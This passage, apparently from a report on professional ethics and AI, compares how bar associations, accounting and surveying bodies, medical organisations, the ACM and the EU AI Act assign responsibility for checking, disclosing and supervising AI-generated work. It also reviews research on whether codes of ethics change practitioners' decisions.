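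The New York State Bar Association places AI recordings under the duty of diligence, alongside verification. This makes sense because a wrong summary of the first client meeting can mislead a lawyer for the rest of the case. The commentary has nearly 20 pages on competence and about eight on fees, but less than a page on communication with clients.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version and covers agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. The bar's main point is that competence requires lawyers to keep control of strategy as well as remove false citations. For example, an agent might read the file in an employment dispute, rank the possible claims and draft a complaint based on the top two. Even if every citation is correct, a lawyer who checks only the citations has let the agent decide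 which claims her client will bring.

The bar prohibits lawyers from letting an agent file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf. They also must not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Within those limits, the more a tool can do by itself, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. Lawyers must also reassess the tool periodically, because suppliers update it, and they need better evidence of its security than the supplier's general marketing.

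The Florida Bar would go further, Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Its proposed advisory opinion advises that agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (question witnesses under oath before trial) or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgement. A flat ban is easier to follow than California's sliding scale because nobody has to decide how much supervision is enough. The ban seems right for depositions, because a lawyer usually gets only one chance to question a witness. It is harder to defend for small claims, where a client might rather use an agent that negotiates within limits she has set than a lawyer whose fee would use up the settlement.

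Lawyers' professional bodies are less definite about whether to tell clients that AI is being used. California's bar requires lawyers to consider disclosure and suggests it may be appropriate where AI materially affects decisions. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority does not require specific disclosures about generative AI, according to *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* in Solicitors Journal. The Law Society, however, advises solicitors to agree with clients whether and how to use it. This leaves the decision largely to the lawyer, who may lose some of the client's trust by disclosing.

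### Accountants, auditors and surveyors

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, published guidance on generative AI and agents in March 2026. *AI-related risks in audit*, from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), describes the three kinds of risk that the guidance covers. For example, an auditor might use AI to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings. The summary could leave out a lawsuit that the board discussed, which the FRC calls a deficient output. The auditor could also misunderstand an accurate summary, for instance by assuming that the board approved a loan it had only discussed. Or the audit firm's method could let staff rely on summaries where auditing standards require them to read the minutes.

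The risk of a flawed method deserves more attention than it usually gets. Most advice about AI tells individuals to check the output, but an auditor who checks every summary and follows her firm's method can still produce a poor audit if the method is wrong. The FRC holds both the firm and the partner in charge of the audit fully responsible for its quality. It also describes its guidance as a "conceptual foundation" for future work, so more detailed requirements are likely.

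In June 2026 the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents the main British and Irish bodies, opened a consultation on a draft statement on the ethical use of AI. The draft builds on accountants' existing concept of a "threat", a circumstance that could lead them to neglect their principles. An accountant faces a self-interest threat if she relies on AI to cut costs at the expense of quality. She faces a self-review threat if her firm helped design the AI system, since she is unlikely to look hard for faults in her own firm's product.

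Under the draft, accountants should be open with clients about AI, use only business versions of tools in a secure environment, and validate all inputs and outputs. Validating literally everything would remove most of the benefit of a tool that sorts 10,000 transactions. The advice from ICAS is easier to follow. ICAS advises accountants to check AI summaries against the original sources and to watch whether the tool is filtering the information they see, because a tool that adapts to their habits may narrow their view.

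The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has a binding standard on the responsible use of AI, which took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies to members and regulated firms whenever AI materially affects their services. A surveyor who values a house with the help of AI must record in writing whether she can rely on the output and why. If a tool produces output in bulk, the firm must check random samples. It must also keep a register of risks, including bias, and tell clients in writing beforehand when and why it will use AI. The written judgement is the most useful of these requirements, because it makes the surveyor form an opinion of the output before she signs and leaves a record of that opinion. It would lose its value if firms gave surveyors a standard paragraph to paste in.

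### Doctors, psychologists and software engineers

In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. In it, the WHO makes more than 40 recommendations, mostly for governments and developers, and warns of automation bias. The WHO has also suggested that governments consider funds to compensate injured patients without proof of fault. Such a fund would help most when an AI error harms a patient even though everyone took proper care, because the patient would otherwise have nobody to sue.

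The American Medical Association (AMA) published principles for AI in November 2023. They call for disclosure to patients and doctors when AI directly affects care, communications or the medical record. The AMA also wants liability to fall on those best placed to know the risks and reduce them. It thinks an organisation that requires doctors to use an AI system in a way that stops them from preventing harm should be liable.

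The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, puts more of the responsibility on the doctor in its 2024 guidance. Under that guidance, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations, and breaches a professional duty by failing to apply human judgement to its output. Understandably, a doctors' association worries about unfair blame and the boards worry about careless doctors. A fair rule needs to address both concerns, because a doctor can be careless even when his employer has made careful work difficult.

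The American Psychological Association (APA) published guidance in June 2025 for psychologists who treat patients. It advises them to obtain informed consent for AI tools, watch for bias and evaluate what the tools produce. The guidance is advisory, but the APA's much older ethics code already requires psychologists to get permission before they record a patient's voice. That rule does not mention AI, but many state licensing boards apply the code, so a psychologist who used an AI scribe without asking would break an enforceable rule.

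Software engineers have codes too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, revised its code in 2018. Under the revised code, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. Under an older code, which the ACM wrote with the engineers' society IEEE, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. An engineer who approves AI-generated code without testing it breaks this rule. But the ACM can do little more than end the engineer's membership, and engineers can keep working without it.

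### The duties of organisations under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates products, but it also places duties on organisations that use AI in their work. The heaviest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An employer that screens applicants with AI must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee it. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

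The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Since February 2025 the Act has also required organisations to make sure staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission proposed that governments encourage organisations to do this, instead of the Act requiring it.

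Most professional drafting with AI falls outside the high-risk category. Lawyers can generally draft contracts with a chatbot, and doctors can write up consultations with an AI scribe that does nothing else, without taking on these duties. The Act also requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. A consultancy that published a report like Deloitte's in Europe could use this exemption if its staff had reviewed the text, even if the review was poor.

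### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Who answers | How much checking | Telling or asking clients | Bias | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York lawyers: guidelines and court rule | The lawyer, with duties for firms and supervisors | Careful review of court papers | Client's consent to recording; no duty to tell the court | One guideline covers bias, reliability and consequential uses | Courts, under the rules of conduct and Part 161 |
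| California lawyers: State Bar guidance | The lawyer | All outputs, with more oversight for more autonomous tools | Consider telling clients; get consent if a tool puts confidential data at risk | Firms should have policies to find and address it | State Bar and courts, under existing rules |
| British accountants: FRC guidance and CCAB draft | The audit firm and lead partner; otherwise the accountant | Safeguards to suit each audit tool; validate all inputs and outputs | Be open with clients | Duty of objectivity, which concerns the accountant's own bias | FRC and professional bodies, under existing standards |
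| Surveyors: RICS standard | The surveyor and the firm | Written judgement on reliability; samples of bulk output | Written notice in advance | Entry in the firm's risk register | RICS |
| WHO principles and guidance | Governments, developers and health providers | Human oversight | Valid consent to use of data | Equity is a core principle | Nobody directly |
| American doctors: AMA principles | Whoever is best placed to prevent the harm | Human review at set points in clinical decisions | Disclose use that affects care or records | Developers and users should reduce it | Nobody directly |
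| American doctors: Federation of State Medical Boards | The doctor | Human judgement on every output | Be open with patients | Doctors should help to identify it | State medical boards, under existing law |
| American psychologists: APA guidance and code | The psychologist | Critical evaluation of output | Informed consent; permission to record | Look for bias in tools | State licensing boards that apply the code |
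| Computing professionals: ACM code | The individual member | Thorough evaluation, with extra care for machine learning | Consent to collection of personal data | Duty not to discriminate | ACM, by ending membership |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | The organisation that uses the system | Competent human oversight and monitoring | Tell people whom the decisions affect | Representative input data, where the organisation controls it | National authorities, with fines |

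The frameworks agree most closely on checking, and none of them allows a professional to rely on AI output merely because it came from a good tool. But they give little guidance on how long to spend checking or what to check first, which is the difficult part for a doctor with two minutes per note.

The frameworks vary most on bias. Accountants use the word mainly for anything that distorts their own judgement, so an accountant could meet a duty to avoid bias and still rely on a tool that describes some groups of people unfairly. California's bar tells firms to have policies for finding and addressing bias, and warns that several AI agents working together can compound it. No framework in the table specifies how many documents a small practice would have to compare to detect a difference between groups.

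Only Part 161, the surveyors' standard and the AI Act have both AI-specific rules and an official who can punish a breach. The others rely on older duties or on goodwill. Older duties can still be enforced, and courts have punished lawyers for invented citations under rules that predate ChatGPT by decades.

### The signed note under two medical frameworks

The doctor who signed an AI-drafted note listing the wrong blood thinner told his patient only that "a tool" helped him take notes. This falls short of both the AMA's principles and the Federation of State Medical Boards' guidance, under which doctors should be open about using AI. The AMA also wants doctors to disclose AI use in a way that suits the patient's language and culture, which matters here because the patient and doctor may not share a first language.

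The two frameworks also agree that he should have applied his own judgement to the draft, but they might divide the responsibility differently. Under the federation's guidance, he is responsible for the result because he chose to use the scribe and signed without reading the list of medicines. Under the AMA's principles, a court or employer would look more closely at the practice. If it had made him use the scribe and given him no time to check the notes, it should bear the liability. If it knew that the scribe misheard certain accents and did not warn him, he would have a partial defence. Neither excuse helps him much here, because the patient had told him herself that she no longer took the drug.

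Both frameworks treat bias as a problem to look for, but neither includes a method the practice could have used to discover that the scribe made more mistakes with the patient's accent. They also don't specify how long the manufacturer may keep recordings of her voice, so she would have to rely on privacy law and the contract between the practice and the manufacturer. The doctor never got her permission to record her, which the APA's code would have required if he had been a psychologist.

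### Whether reading a code changes decisions

One experiment suggests that a code of ethics may have little effect on the people who read it. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. Participants told to consider the ACM's code did not make noticeably different decisions from the others.

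The experiment measured answers to written cases after a brief look at the code, and nobody would have faced consequences for breaking it. Years of training under a code whose violation can end a career might have more effect. The experiment also took place before generative AI, so it did not cover AI drafts. But it gives professional bodies a reason to doubt that circulating a code will change much by itself.

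By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles had worked in medicine because of four things that AI development lacked. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, whereas developers also serve employers and shareholders. Medicine has a long history of working out what good conduct means, tested methods for turning principles into decisions, and legal and professional bodies that hold doctors to account. Without these supports, he thought, agreement on words like "fairness" could hide deep disagreement about what to do.

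Mittelstadt's argument is about the people who build AI, and it is more encouraging for the professionals who use it. Doctors, lawyers and auditors already have most of the four supports. A lawyer who wonders whether to check a chatbot's citations can rely on a settled duty to the court, a long line of decisions about that duty and a regulator who enforces it. Consultants and software engineers have much weaker supports, so their codes of ethics probably have less effect. Even the older professions still have weak methods for turning principles into decisions about AI. For example, they lack advice on detecting bias.

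### Where ethical concerns get lost

Good supports may still not be enough, because a concern can get lost between a person's conscience and the finished work. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems that help to combat human trafficking. They chose this field because people who work in it usually care about its purpose, so commercial greed could not easily explain every failure. They found four points at which concerns could still get lost.

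Practitioners may not notice an ethical problem. One interviewee, who worked on investigations that combine visa records, travel histories and financial data, had little to say when asked whether the indicators might lead to racial profiling. Others may notice a problem but give it less weight than something else. An interviewee who sold software for assessing supply chains said that "we still need to drive revenue first". Practitioners may also lack the power to act. The developer of a prototype for detecting forced labour wanted to spend time with the people it would affect, but had neither the money nor the mandate. Others passed the responsibility on, such as a developer who thought ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology.

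Even a concern that somebody acts on may not last. One interviewee described tools that organisations abandoned after staff left. In other projects, the concern lasted because the team had built it into the product. A chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation had a quick-exit button and collected no IP addresses, in case an abuser was watching. In another project, frontline staff wanted photographs in a tool for workers, but the team left them out because they might have put the workers at risk. A member of that team attributed this to the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

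The interviewees were not professionals drafting documents with generative AI, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on interviews without observing people at work. But the four points are easy to recognise in professional practice. A social worker may not notice that an AI summary plays down a woman's illnesses. A clinic manager may know that an AI scribe mishears some patients but still value the time it saves. A junior lawyer may want to check a partner's citations but feel unable to. A firm may check every citation for six months after a scandal, then gradually stop.

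Each failure needs a different remedy. Training can help the social worker, but the manager should have to justify his choice to someone else, and the junior needs authority. A document that tells all three to "use AI responsibly" gives them little help.

### Guidance that small practices cannot follow

Professional bodies can also ask for more than their members can do. Walter (2026), in *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw*, thinks American guidance is generally sound but assumes resources that most law practices lack. By his account, lawyers are expected under Formal Opinion 512 to investigate suppliers, keep training records, document their choice of tools and maintain a written AI policy. A large firm can give this work to a committee, its security staff and its general counsel, but a lawyer who practises alone must do it all herself.

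Walter advises businesses on AI governance, so he has a commercial interest in compliance being difficult, but the point is sound. A lawyer who cannot meet a dozen demands may give up on all of them, including the two or three that protect her clients most. Professional bodies could help by vetting common tools and publishing the results, so thousands of lawyers would not each have to read the same contract. They could also name the few duties nobody may skip, such as opening every cited judgment and keeping client secrets out of tools that learn from them.

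England's High Court gave another reason to doubt guidance in 2025, when it dealt with the invented cases in *Ayinde*. Lawyers already had plenty of warnings about chatbots, and the judges concluded that professional bodies had to make sure lawyers followed guidance as well as publish it. American experience also suggests that guidance is not enough, but the evidence is weaker. Lawyers there were still citing invented cases long after Formal Opinion 512 appeared, but their use of AI had grown so much that there might have been far more invented citations without the opinion.

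### What a code gives people to appeal to

Defenders of codes can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it measures the wrong thing. A code can be useful even if it does not change its reader's mind, because other people can appeal to it when they judge her work or challenge her instructions.

Published guidance helps courts by making it harder to plead ignorance. Solicitors Journal expects English judges to take professional guidance into account when deciding what a reasonable solicitor would have done. Once a risk is well known and advice about it exists, a client can more easily argue that a firm without basic controls was negligent, so even guidance that nobody can enforce directly may cost a firm money.

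A code also helps a junior who receives a bad instruction, or who works in a group like the one in *Johnson v. Dunn* that did not expect its lawyers to check a senior colleague's citations. In its guidance, the State Bar of California tells junior lawyers to exercise their own judgement and not to use AI at a supervisor's direction in a way that breaks their duties. A junior who asks to check citations may sound as if she distrusts her boss, but she can more easily say that the bar requires the check. However, a partner can still punish her in ways that are hard to prove, and the guidance helps only juniors who know about it.

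When managers want faster work, employers can use a code to justify the time spent on checks, and clients can use it to ask a firm about its practices. A firm that has written rules and trains its staff to follow them is also in a better position if something goes wrong, as the firm in the Delaware fee dispute was.

However, that benefit could tempt a firm to collect policies and training certificates mainly to protect itself, since Solicitors Journal describes a record of a firm's checks as potential "litigation armour". Courts can discourage this by asking for evidence that staff followed the policies. Butler Snow would have struggled to provide such evidence for its rule on ChatGPT.

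The defenders' reply is plausible, but researchers have tested it far less thoroughly than the effect of reading a code. Part 161 has applied to New York's state courts since June 2026, so researchers could test the reply by comparing the rate of invented citations there before and after that date with the rate in states without such a rule. They would need to count filings as well as errors, and to allow for judges who look harder once a rule exists.
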